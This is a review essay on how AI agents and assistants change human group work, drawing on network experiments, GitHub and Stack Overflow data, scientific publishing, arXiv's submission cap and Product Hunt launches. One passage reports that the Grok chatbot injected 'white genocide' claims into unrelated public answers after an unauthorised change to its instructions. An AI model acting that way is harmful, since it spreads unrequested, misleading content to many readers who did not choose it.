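The experiment with an AI devil's advocate suggested that an uncomfortable discussion can still be useful. When participants repeated the survival ranking alone, those who had talked with another person and a contrarian agent improved by 0.85 standard deviations more than those from all-human groups.

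### When people have less to settle

Adding AI to a team may also make people talk less. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) compared all-human teams with teams in which an AI agent took one of the roles. Members of all-human teams spoke more often and for longer. In the mixed teams, the agent talked more than the people did. The researchers suggest that mixed teams may have performed worse partly because they communicated less, but people may also talk less because their team is already doing badly.

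The clearest evidence that a machine can change how people treat one another comes from an experiment without a language model. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) found that pairs of remote drivers became less willing to take turns giving way when they had steering assistance, and stayed less willing after it was removed. The researchers varied the kind of assistance and whether the drivers could communicate.

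Automatic braking made people more likely to give way, according to a summary by Sony CSL, the laboratory where Kasahara works. Automatic steering prevented mutual concessions from developing. Communication generally encouraged mutual concessions, but it did not help drivers with automatic steering because they hardly used it.

Shirado and colleagues think the two kinds of assistance differ because automatic braking supports people's own choices, while automatic steering replaces them. A driver with automatic braking still has to decide whether to let the other go first, whereas automatic steering leaves the two drivers less to settle. Yasseri and colleagues note that the researchers could see the effect on concessions because they tracked concessions over successive rounds instead of measuring only immediate performance.

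A later experiment shows that people can perform better while cooperating less. In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) found that a more realistic setting and steering assistance both improved performance. The realistic setting did so by encouraging people to communicate and return each other's concessions, while the assistance reduced their need to coordinate and turned their attention to their own interests. When people had both, the assistance had the stronger effect.

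An LLM could plausibly have either kind of effect on colleagues. If Tomas and Iman disagree about when the bookkeeper should start, an assistant could point out the disagreement and leave them to resolve it, or it could pick a date, which would spare them the argument but might leave them no better prepared for the next one. The driving experiments make this worth testing, but they involved only one kind of concession, repeated many times. Colleagues can return a favour weeks later and in a different form, which may give them more chances to repair whatever the assistant disrupts.

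## Experiments on networks of people and AI agents

In the driving experiments, each person dealt with only one other person. In a larger group, a machine can also affect people who never encounter it, because they see the behavior of people it has influenced. Researchers trace these effects by putting people and AI agents in a network, controlling who sees whose work, and letting the work pass from one participant to another.

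A network experiment could seat nine people in three rows of three, each with a draft of the charity's fundraising letter. Each person reads the drafts of the people in front, behind and on either side, picks one, rewrites it and leaves the room. Nine newcomers then take the seats and do the same with the new drafts. After several rounds, the researcher can see whether the letters have improved and whether they have become more alike. The simplest version, a chain, has only one seat, so each newcomer works from the draft the previous person left.

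The researcher repeats the experiment with only LLMs as participants, and again with a mixture of people and LLMs. Hemmatian and colleagues treat all-human and all-AI networks as the two ends of a range. Although a hybrid network contains both people and LLMs, its results may not fall between those of the all-human and all-AI networks.

This method gives researchers a lot of control, but the groups are unusual. Participants typically make one contribution and leave. They never talk to one another, and nobody tells them which neighbours are AI. These groups are more like strangers reposting each other's messages than a committee whose members know each other's strengths.

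### Bots with a little randomness

Experiments on networks of people and bots predate LLMs. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) found that people solved coordination puzzles faster with the help of slightly random bots. The researchers recruited 4,000 people for 230 networks of 20 positions. Each person chose green, orange or purple and could see only their neighbours' colours. The group had five minutes to reach an arrangement in which no neighbours matched. Groups often got stuck because everyone had made the best choice available to them but some neighbours still matched.

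In most of the networks, three bots took the place of three people. The bots normally chose whichever colour reduced clashes, but Shirado and Christakis had them choose at random 0%, 10% or 30% of the time and placed them in three kinds of position. Only bots with 10% randomness in the best-connected positions clearly helped, cutting the median solution time from 232 seconds to 103. One of nine combinations might look good by luck, although a test across all the conditions also found a difference (p = 0.024). Bots that never chose at random made the people around them more rigid, and those people stayed stuck for longer.

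In *Simple autonomous agents can enhance creative semantic discovery by human groups*, Ueshima, Jones and Christakis (2024) had 1,875 people, in groups of 15, search 20,000 nouns for the one worth the most points. People who could see their neighbours' guesses and scores did better than people working alone. Adding two bots that carried words between distant parts of the network made no overall difference. Bots that passed on the guess most similar to the others nearby helped, but only in the easier searches.

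Ueshima and colleagues chose simple bots so they would know exactly what the bots were doing. These bots could only repeat words people had already thought of, whereas an LLM can add its own.

### Stories on a grid

Doshi and Hauser compared stories by writers who never saw one another's work. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) had participants pick a story from a neighbouring position in a five-by-five grid and elaborate on it. Every position began with the same story, in which a man called John cannot find his door key until he hears his cat playing with it inside. The grid went through 25 rounds. Across two of the networks, 879 people took part, and GPT-4o supplied the AI agents.

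Other people rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 5. Shiiku and colleagues measured the stories' diversity on a scale from 0, where stories use the same distinctive words, to 1, where they share none.

| Average over 25 rounds | People only | AI only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 2.48 | 3.57 | 2.33 |
| Diversity | 0.823 | 0.880 | 0.860 |

The AI-only network began with the most diverse stories, while the hybrid network began at about the human level. Diversity then fell by 0.034 in the AI-only network and rose by 0.098 in the hybrid network, which finished as the most diverse of the three. People stayed close to the original story, keeping John, the cat and the keys to the end of the human-only network. GPT-4o soon dropped these details, and its stories drifted towards a theme of their own, with words such as "universe" and "celestial". Stories in the hybrid network drew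 on both the original story and GPT-4o's theme.

This fits the idea that people supplied continuity and GPT-4o supplied novelty, but a mixed collection can be diverse even if its writers don't influence one another. Suppose two human stories differ by 0.82 on average, two AI stories by 0.88, and a human story and an AI story by 0.95. In a large collection with equal numbers of each, half of all pairs are mixed, so the average difference is 0.90, higher than among the human stories or the AI stories alone. To find out what interaction added, Shiiku and colleagues would need to compare the hybrid network with a nominal group made by pooling stories from the other two networks.

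Luck may also have affected the results, because each condition seems to have been a single network. A grid of 25 positions has room for 625 contributions over 25 rounds, and exactly 625 people took part in the human-only condition, once each. If one early writer had sent John to the moon, that story might have influenced many later ones. Judging by the number of requests sent to it, GPT-4o seems to have written 371 of the hybrid network's 625 stories, or 59%, although Shiiku and colleagues describe an equal split.

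Despite the hybrid network's gain in diversity, raters scored its stories more than a point lower for creativity, on average, than the AI-only stories, which GPT-4o wrote. The hybrid network's stories did improve over time.

### Opinions about red meat

Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, used the same kind of grid to study disagreement over whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. At the start, statements answering yes filled the upper half of the grid and statements answering no the lower half. In each of eight rounds, participants saw their neighbours' statements, chose the one they thought the group would most likely agree with, and reworded it to reflect the group's views. The AI was Grok-4-Fast.

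Another model labelled each statement 1 for yes, −1 for no, or 0 for neutral or mixed. Polarisation was the variance of these labels, which is 1 for an even split between yes and no and 0 for complete agreement. After eight rounds, polarisation was 0.20 in the hybrid network, 0.36 on average in AI-only networks and 0.45 in the human-only network.

Gaubert and colleagues ran the AI-only version 21 times but the human and hybrid versions only once each, and they call their results preliminary. The 95% confidence interval for the average of the AI-only runs was 0.22 to 0.49, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 across individual runs. If the human and hybrid networks vary as much, two runs of the same kind would often differ by more than the 0.25 that separated the hybrid network from the human one, so a single run of each is weak evidence of a difference between them.

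The prompt also affected polarisation. In AI-only networks, average polarisation was 0.36 when Gaubert and colleagues told Grok to give the group's likely view and 0.57 when they told it to give its own opinion. Changing a few lines of the prompt made almost as much difference as replacing half the people with AI appeared to make.

Statements answering no disappeared from the hybrid network, leaving mostly yes and neutral ones. So even if the hybrid result holds up, low polarisation does not necessarily mean that the two sides met in the middle. For example, 18 yes statements and seven neutral ones would give a score of 0.20. Gaubert and colleagues suggest that Grok may have acted as a mediator, as Tessler and colleagues' system did, or may have added useful randomness, as the colour-choosing bots did. Because participants were guessing what the group would accept, the scores do not show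 whether anybody changed their mind about red meat.

### A search for a hidden word

*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reports a third experiment, which was repeated many more times than the two grid experiments, with about 200 games of each main kind. In each game, players tried to find a hidden word, such as "compass" or "satellite", over a chain of ten rounds. A player made ten guesses and saw a score for each, based on how similar its meaning was to the hidden word's. The next player received the best guess as a hint. Finding the word scored about 202, but players did not know the maximum.

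In human-only games, a different person played each round. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from June 2025, played every round of the AI-only games. In hybrid games, Li and colleagues assigned each round at random to a person or to Gemini, and people did not know that AI might have produced their hint. Some people also played whole games alone.

The best scores, averaged over all rounds, were 87.76 in hybrid games and 65.25 in Gemini-only games, with human-only games in between. The hybrid games meet the definition of synergy because they beat both people alone and AI alone, but most of their advantage was speed. They led in the early and middle rounds, and human-only games had caught up by the last two. Gemini-only games stopped improving after about the fifth round.

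Gemini stayed too close to its hints. When it played with copies of itself, it guessed words related to the hint in 99% of rounds, whether the hint was good or bad, according to another AI model that classified the players' strategies. For "compass", its guesses clustered around musical instruments. People were more willing to try an unrelated word when the hint had a low score. The 100 guesses in a typical AI-only game included only 37 different words, compared with 58 in a hybrid game and 86 when one person played alone.

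Li and colleagues' tests somewhat overstate the certainty of the results because they count every round as a separate observation, although the ten rounds of a game build on one another. Counting each game once would divide the test statistics by at most the square root of ten, and the hybrids' lead over the best AI-only arrangement would still be clearly statistically significant.

### Whether the parts simply add up

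A mixed group of people and AI agents can beat an AI-only group just because it contains some better players. To test whether the mixture itself has an effect (non-additivity), researchers can compare each type of member in mixed and unmixed groups.

Suppose people score 80 in human-only groups and an AI scores 60 in AI-only groups. If neither is affected by the other, a group that is half people and half AI should average 70. Say that it averages 78, because people still score 80 but the AI now scores 76. With *p* as the proportion of turns that people take, the departure from simple addition is:

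*p* × (people's score in mixed groups − people's score in human-only groups) + (1 − *p*) × (AI's score in mixed groups − AI's score in AI-only groups)

Here that is half of 0 plus half of 16, or 8 points. The formula shows how large the difference is and which members account for it. It also separates non-additivity from synergy. The group in this example did better than simple addition predicts, but at 78 it still did worse than a group made up only of people.

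Li and colleagues made both comparisons. Gemini scored 0.62 standard deviations higher in hybrid games than in games among copies of itself. People scored only 0.03 standard deviations higher in hybrid games than in human-only games, a difference that could easily be chance, although the paper's introduction describes people as doing slightly better. Both Gemini and people made a wider variety of guesses in hybrid games. Mixing people and AI therefore did change the results, but almost all of the change in scores came from the AI's turns.

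Li and colleagues conclude that the agents modified their behaviour. The agents did make different guesses, but Gemini may have been following the same rule throughout. A player who always searches close to the hint will do better after somebody else moves the hint to a better place. Researchers could check this by giving Gemini the hints it received in hybrid games again, this time outside any group. If it did equally well, better hints would explain its improvement, and somebody who knew how Gemini responded to every hint could have predicted it. People might still be essential for producing those hints.

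### An AI partner that almost never explored

Li and colleagues' result may depend partly on how badly Gemini played alone, which left it so much room to improve that almost any interruption might have helped. When they alternated Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the average score rose to 72.83, even though GPT-5.1 was also weak alone, scoring 64.08. That increase was about a third of what Gemini gained from playing with people.

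Gemini's weakness persisted across several settings. Li and colleagues gave it the full history of guesses, let agents pass each other advice, and varied how random its choices were, but none of this raised its scores significantly. None of the changes included an instruction to give up on a poor hint, which is the obvious remedy. A different kind of AI, such as a short program with access to the same word-similarity data, could probably identify the hidden word from a handful of scores, with hardly any exploration.

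Replacing half the people with Gemini made the search faster than in human-only games, and this result does not depend on how badly Gemini did by itself. The claim of synergy is less secure, because a model that explored well might beat the hybrids without help. The test of non-additivity might also come out differently with such a model, which would have less to gain from human hints.

In a similar experiment by much the same research group, the hybrids did worse than people alone. Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*, had chains of participants tell GPT-5 how to write code to reproduce a picture of an animal. At each step, the participant chose the better of the last two versions and gave instructions for improving it. The pictures improved over 15 rounds when people gave the instructions and got worse when GPT-5 did. People's instructions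 averaged 18 words and GPT-5's averaged 755, but limiting GPT-5 to 30 words did not help.

The published ratings make it possible to compare the hybrid chains with simple addition:

| Share of turns taken by people | Rating of the final pictures | Rating if the parts simply added up |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.70 | |
| 75% | 2.23 | 2.45 |
| 50% | 2.02 | 2.19 |
| 25% | 1.85 | 1.94 |
| 0% | 1.68 | |

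All three mixtures fell below the prediction, although only the largest shortfall is clearly more than chance. One bad set of instructions can spoil the work that later participants inherit. In the word search, a computer scored every guess, so nobody could mistake a bad guess for a good one, and a wild guess did little harm. In the picture experiment, someone had to judge which picture was better, and GPT-5 was poor at telling good results from bad. This difference may explain why variety helped only in the word search, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

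Ten people who each completed whole chains alone produced nearly the same results as the chains with a new person at each step, so a human advantage need not come from people working together.

### Two good partners who do not understand each other

Adding a strong AI to a group doesn't guarantee that the group will perform well either. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, studied the smallest possible network, a pair. One partner described an abstract figure and the other tried to pick it out of ten. They swapped roles after each turn. In the last of five blocks, pairs of people were right 93% of the time and pairs of GPT-5 agents 99%. Pairs with one person and one GPT-5 agent were right only about 70% of the time, well below the 96% average of the other two rates.

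People tended to compare the figures to things, such as an ice skater, and shortened their descriptions from about 20 words to six as they learned what their partner understood. GPT-5 mostly listed shapes and positions, and two copies of it kept exchanging descriptions of more than 50 words but made almost no mistakes. When Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to be brief and use comparisons, its messages became as short as people's. Accuracy in mixed pairs improved slightly but remained well below that of human pairs, which suggests that describing figures in a similar style is not enough if partners see different things in them.

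Larger groups had similar trouble in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*. Over 40 rounds, randomly paired members described one abstract shape, saw each other's description and learned how similar the two were. The researchers varied the proportion of AI agents and measured how alike the final descriptions were:

| Share of AI agents | 0% | 12.5% | 33.3% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
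| Similarity of descriptions | 0.695 | 0.751 | 0.534 | 0.594 | 0.725 |

A few agents helped people agree, because the agents tended to adopt human descriptions. When agents made up a third or a half of the group, neither side fully adapted to the other. At 75%, people moved towards the agents' descriptions, and the group agreed again. These groups settled on words such as "triangle" and "square", whereas groups with few agents had settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit".

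Hemmatian and colleagues' inverted U predicts the early rise and the fall, but not the recovery. The pattern may not be general. When the researchers used a weaker model for a third of the members, similarity was 0.725 rather than 0.534. The 12.5% condition included only three agents, which implies about 24 members, so the small rise there could reflect the quirks of a few people.

Describing a figure requires two people to understand the words in the same way, whereas a player in the word search could benefit from a hint without knowing why anyone had thought of it. Mixed groups may therefore do better when members can use each other's results than when they have to see things the same way. No experiment has yet tested this by changing only that requirement.

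### Networks made only of AI

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied groups of AI agents using a naming game based on an earlier experiment, in which pairs gain points for choosing the same word. A group of 24 copies of one model soon agreed on a word. When agents had only two letters to choose from, their first choices showed no clear preference, yet the groups settled on one letter much more often than the other.

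The researchers traced the source of the preference in Llama 3.1. On its first turn, an agent chose M 50.8% of the time and Q 49.2%. After a match, it almost always repeated its letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switched. This pattern favors neither letter, and on the second turn agents still chose M 48.7% of the time.

By the third turn, the share of agents choosing M had risen to 56.3%. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M, failing both times, chose M next 84.8% of the time. If the letters were equivalent, an agent with the opposite history, Q against M and then M against Q, would choose Q just as often, but it did so only 45.1% of the time. Agents who chose M then met others who had also come to favour it, and their successes reinforced the choice. The bias therefore came from how the model responded to certain histories, which agents acquired only by playing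 with one another.

Chance matters less in larger groups, where early luck averages out. In a study of group size published in PNAS in August 2026, Flint and colleagues found that a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but that groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents for one pair of words to about 10,000 for another. A test with ten agents could therefore mislead researchers about what a thousand would do.

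We should not expect groups of people to show the same biases, since even different models do not share them. Models differ just as much in how firmly they hold to a convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used a rival word and found that the share needed to convert the group ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the word. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), some models' conventions gave way to a minority of 20%, and others never gave way. Experiments with people usually put the share needed at about 25%.

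Every agent in a group was a copy of the same model, so all of them shared any slight quirk it had. People have different quirks, which may cancel out. The results also do not carry over directly to hybrid groups, where an agent's history would include the choices of people who respond differently.

Hemmatian and colleagues write that group bias without individual bias has no known counterpart in people. Flint Ashery and colleagues also think it may be specific to LLMs, but call for tests with people. Such a test would be expensive, since 40 groups of 24 would need 960 participants. The same word would have to win in at least 27 of the groups before chance became an unlikely explanation.

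## Observations of workplaces, online communities and science

The groups in the network experiments existed only for the experiment. Companies, online communities and scientific fields have used AI for years, under their own rules and for their own reasons. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reports that most evidence on how AI affects human abilities covers individuals over minutes to weeks, and that researchers largely infer the effects on organisations. Records of real use cover longer periods and include people other than the user.

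In these observational studies, nobody assigned the AI at random. To estimate its effect, researchers usually take the change in groups with AI and subtract the change in similar groups without it. This works only if both kinds of group would have changed equally without AI, and a team that adopts new tools because it is already growing might have gained more anyway.

### Code that somebody has to review

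Anyone can read the code of open-source software and propose changes to it. On GitHub, the largest site for such projects, people do this by submitting a pull request. The project's core developers discuss the request, ask for corrections and decide whether to merge it. GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code, was released as a limited preview in June 2021 and became available to everyone a year later. It can save time for the person writing the code, but someone else still has to review the result.

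In *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*, Song, Agarwal and Wen (2024) used GitHub's private records to identify which projects had developers using Copilot. They followed 4,491 projects with Copilot and 3,146 without it during 2021 and 2022. They compared each project with Copilot to a weighted mix of projects without it that had followed a similar path beforehand.

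| Monthly measure for a project | Estimated effect of Copilot |
|---|---|
| Pull requests merged | +5.9% |
| Developers with a merged pull request | +3.4% |
| Merged pull requests per developer | +2.1% |
| Average time from submission to merging | +8% |
| Comments per merged pull request | +6.5% |
| Pull requests merged within three days | +4.1% |

Projects gained overall because they merged more code, and more of it quickly, but each change also waited longer. If a project merges 100 changes a month and each waits six days, about 20 are waiting at any moment. Raising the number of merges and the wait by the estimated percentages brings that to nearly 23. The 8% increase in waiting is elapsed time, not time reviewers spent working. The study also leaves out rejected pull requests, which someone had to read too.

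Song and colleagues found that core developers completed more reviews after Copilot arrived, which suggests that they were not too busy writing their own code to review other people's. The main rival explanation is that projects adopt Copilot when they are about to become busier. To test it, the researchers predicted each project's use of Copilot from what its developers' collaborators were doing on other projects, and reached similar conclusions. Bug reports increased in total but not per merged pull request, so the extra code does not seem to have been worse.

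Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied 2,755 projects owned by Microsoft, whose employees had early access to Copilot. Copilot's preview officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript, so the researchers compared projects in those languages with projects in others, such as Java and C. Projects in supported languages added 17.7% more lines of code and received 4.3% more pull requests, but they also needed 2.4% more follow-up corrections for a given number of pull requests.

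Coding work seems to have shifted from the most active contributors to the least active. Among the quarter of contributors who had been most active before Copilot, commits (saved changes to the code) fell by 19% and reviews rose by 6.5%. Among the least active, commits rose by 43.5%.

Some of this pattern may have nothing to do with Copilot. After an unusually busy or quiet year, people tend to return to their usual level of activity. Xu and colleagues sorted contributors by their past commits, and their published equations have no separate term for this tendency. It would not explain why the most active people reviewed more, although the difference in reviewing between them and other contributors falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The tendency does not affect the result about corrections, which compares whole projects. The researchers also could not see who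 used Copilot and had to infer it from the programming language.

Song and colleagues found that core developers gained more than others, with their share of merged pull requests rising by 5.4 percentage points from an average of 83%. This conflicts less with Xu and colleagues' findings than it seems to, because Song and colleagues counted merged pull requests, while Xu and colleagues counted commits. When Xu and colleagues looked at pull requests submitted, core contributors did not differ clearly from the rest. Both studies suggest that code from less involved contributors takes up more of other people's time. In Song and colleagues' data, the wait for such code and the amount of discussion about it both grew relative to the project's average.

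### When agents submit the code

Both studies end in 2022. Since then, AI agents have begun to write and submit whole pull requests, and by June 2026 they were opening more than 17 million a month on GitHub, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). The same paper cites figures from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring developers' work. Faros compared the periods of lowest and highest AI use at organisations with 22,000 developers in all. In the periods of highest use, the median time in review was 5.4 times as long, and 31.3% more pull requests were merged without any review.

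*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, reports that in the same data, individuals' gains persisted while review times, bugs and incidents grew several times faster. But a company's period of highest AI use is probably also its most recent, so other changes, such as staff cuts or more ambitious projects, may have affected the results. Faros also sells tools to companies worried about these problems.

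Public projects may be adapting to pull requests from AI agents. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that these projects review agents' pull requests less often than people's, but the gap is narrowing, while the review rate for people's pull requests has stayed stable. The figures count any visible review, whether it was a careful reading or a quick approval.

One response is to have AI review the code as well. In February 2025, GitHub introduced an AI reviewer that comments on pull requests but leaves the decision to a person. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) found that projects received many more pull requests just after adopting it, perhaps because contributors could expect instant feedback. Submissions from people later declined, while those from automated accounts stayed high. Review became faster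 for people's submissions but slower for automated ones. The maintainers' total workload grew, even though the tool made part of their work more efficient.

Most of those automated accounts were older programs that follow fixed rules to do tasks such as updating a component. Only 13 of 119 were AI agents, and they accounted for 1.7% of pull requests, so the study provides little evidence about how AI reviewers handle submissions from AI authors. Projects also chose whether to adopt the reviewer, and those that expected a large number of submissions had more reason to do so. This could explain some of the increase.

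Other projects, such as the web browser Ladybird, now accept code only from their own maintainers, and GitHub lets projects limit outsiders' open pull requests or turn pull requests off. In January 2026 cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws after AI-generated reports took up its maintainers' time and revealed few real flaws. Such rules protect reviewers but shut out newcomers who would have sent good work. They also make the problem harder to study, because projects that turn off pull requests drop out of researchers' samples of new pull requests.

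### Questions that nobody posts

Burton and colleagues worried that programmers would ask chatbots instead of posting on Stack Overflow. Using the site's records, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs reported in 2024 that activity there fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites. The similar sites were Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time.

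Stack Overflow was already declining before ChatGPT. Comparing it with the other sites helps to separate ChatGPT's effect from that earlier decline, but cannot rule out a problem that affected only Stack Overflow. The lost posts do not seem to have been only repetitive or trivial questions, since the average quality of posts, judged by users' votes, did not change noticeably, and experienced users cut back about as much as new ones. A separate 2024 study by Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen found instead that the decline was concentrated among newer users. They found no similar fall in programmers' communities on Reddit, where people also come for company.

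The decline has continued, and by the end of 2025 monthly questions had dropped to roughly their level at the site's launch in 2008. Many other causes could have contributed over three years, so the 25% estimate is better evidence of ChatGPT's effect than the much larger fall since then.

By contrast, more people took part in the open-source projects that used Copilot. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to what people do together in each community. Someone on Stack Overflow mostly wants an answer, which a chatbot can supply. An open-source contributor wants to change a shared program and perhaps build a reputation, and AI makes this easier.

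AI can also pass knowledge from some people to others. Riva and colleagues describe a company that gave 5,172 customer-support workers, in stages, an assistant that had learned from the best performers' messages. With it, workers solved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least skilled and experienced solved 30% more. Workers kept part of their gains during outages of the assistant. The best performers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. If they also have less reason to work out new answers, the assistant may eventually run short of good examples, just as Stack Overflow's readers run short of new answers, but nobody has shown that this has happened at the company.

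### More papers, narrower science

Science offers the largest set of records. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, Nature, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers. Physics World reports that the papers date from 1980 to 2025 and cover physics, biology, chemistry, geology, materials science and medicine. A language model identified the papers whose research had used AI. Compared with experts' labels, it scored 0.875, where 1 would mean it found every such paper and flagged no others.

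Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Yet AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% narrower range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. Hao and colleagues attribute this to AI drawing research towards subjects with plenty of data, where it automates established work more than it opens new fields.

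The figures for individual scientists almost certainly overstate how much AI helps them. Well-funded laboratories and ambitious researchers are more likely to adopt new methods, and they would have published more anyway. Subjects with plenty of data may also have been attracting scientists for reasons other than AI. Since the papers go back to 1980, many used forms of AI that have little in common with a chatbot.

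Science as a whole could cover more topics even if a set of papers that use AI covers fewer than an equal number that don't. Suppose 100 papers written without AI cover 50 topics, and 100 written with it cover 48. If scientists using AI can write 300 papers in the time that 100 used to take, those 300 may well cover more than 50 topics.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers that used AI scored higher on measures of novelty and citations, especially when the researchers had adapted AI to their own field instead of simply importing it. This is compatible with Hao and colleagues' result, because each paper can be more novel than the average earlier one while the papers resemble one another more. Doshi and Hauser found the same pattern in short stories.

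AI can also lead scientists to study neglected subjects. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins and is not a language model. After its release, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown rose by 15–40% relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. Early drug development showed no such shift. The result fits the idea that scientists choose subjects with available data, because AlphaFold supplied data where there had been none. A chatbot that summarises existing papers is less useful for subjects with few papers.

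### Two papers a month

When scientists write more papers, other people have to check them. Researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields post papers on arXiv, a free online archive, usually before a journal has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check that each paper meets basic standards. The archive received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024, about double the number eight years earlier. By September 2026, monthly submissions had nearly doubled again, to 40,363.

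From 1 October 2026, each person may submit only two papers a month to arXiv. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that before AI, people could only write papers so fast, and moderators only had to restrain the few who went well beyond that pace. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Boboris calls the new limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

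Gault (2026) reports for the news site 404 Media that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a fairly small proportion of authors were taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time with poor papers. Other authors' work could wait days or weeks as a result. arXiv also complains of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of researchers who split one study into several articles.

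Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit makes the amount of science on record depend on how much time volunteers can spare. Researchers with AI and automated laboratories can now go from a question to a result in days, and some may have more than two good papers a month. The number of submissions cannot settle this dispute because it includes both good and bad papers. Even if every extra paper were good, someone would still have to check it, and the queue would delay everyone else's papers.

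Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, another record. That is 4.4% more than in September, compared with average monthly growth of about 2.8% over the previous two years. One month is too little to judge the policy, because submissions might have risen even more without it. Still, a limit on each person does not limit the total, since 30,000 people submitting two papers each would send arXiv 60,000. The blogger telescoper (2026) adds that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting.

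Some conference organisers are also turning to AI reviewers. The organisers of a 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received more than 23,000 papers and produced AI reviews of them within a day. Xu and colleagues' paper on AI code review cites research by Baumann and others, which found that AI reviewers' judgements varied less than people's. If several reviews of a paper come from similar models, their agreement adds little information, for the same reason that agreement between several chatbots adds little.

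### AI answers in public threads

On the social media platform X, AI can reach people more directly, even if they never asked for it. A user can tag the chatbot Grok under someone's post to ask whether the post is true, and everyone who reads the thread can see the answer. Grok then acts as a shared assistant for a group with no fixed membership, most of whom did not choose the question or write anything in the thread.

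A chatbot's mistake in a public thread, like one in a team chat, reaches everyone reading, but any of them can spot it. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. Users quickly noticed because they could compare its answers across threads. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the model's instructions.

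The effect of such answers on a discussion is hard to measure because people tend to ask Grok about posts that are already in dispute. Threads with a Grok answer would therefore probably contain more disagreement even if the answer had no effect. Researchers would need to compare threads that were equally heated before anybody tagged Grok, or persuade the platform to withhold some answers at random.

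X attaches corrections called Community Notes to misleading posts, and since July 2025 it has allowed AI systems to write some of them. People still rate the notes, and X publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Comparing published notes by people and by AI would leave out the notes that raters rejected or never reached. AI can write far more notes than people can, but raters have limited time, so a large number of AI notes could delay good ones by people, much as weak papers delay good ones on arXiv.

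### Founders who work alone

People who have AI may also decide that they no longer need a group. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) covers 160,143 launches between April 2020 and July 2025 on Product Hunt, a website where people present new digital products and visitors vote on them. Launches rose from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. By 2025, launches by people working alone had grown nearly 90% more than launches by teams. The shift was largest in categories where teams had been most common, such as financial technology.

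Many of these products were brief experiments, and the share of solo founders' products with no update within a year rose from 95.1% to 97%. Solo founders' products also became more distinctive, in that they combined labels in ways that were rare among other products launched the same day. This is some evidence against homogenisation, although a product with an unusual combination of labels can still work much like its rivals.

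Teams' share of each day's top ten products rose from 50% to 53%, while their share of all launches fell by two percentage points. The top-ten share rose most for teams of five or more. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI lowers the barrier to entry but does not replace the experience of several people.

Another possible explanation is that more products launched while the top ten stayed the same size, so a place in it became harder to win. Teams already did better at higher ranks, with 50% of the top ten but only 38% of the top thirty, so the tougher competition alone could have raised their share without any change in how good their products were. Larger teams may also have more friends who vote.

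The researchers compared periods before and after ChatGPT's release and could not see who used AI, so their results do not show that teams gain more from AI than individuals do. But the surge in solo launches did not push teams out of the top places, which suggests that a chatbot is not a full substitute for colleagues.

### A research sprint

Records like these seldom show what happens inside a team. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) watched three teams of four AI researchers try to produce an empirical paper in 100 minutes. A silent observer sat with each team. The participants could use Claude, ChatGPT and other assistants as they liked.

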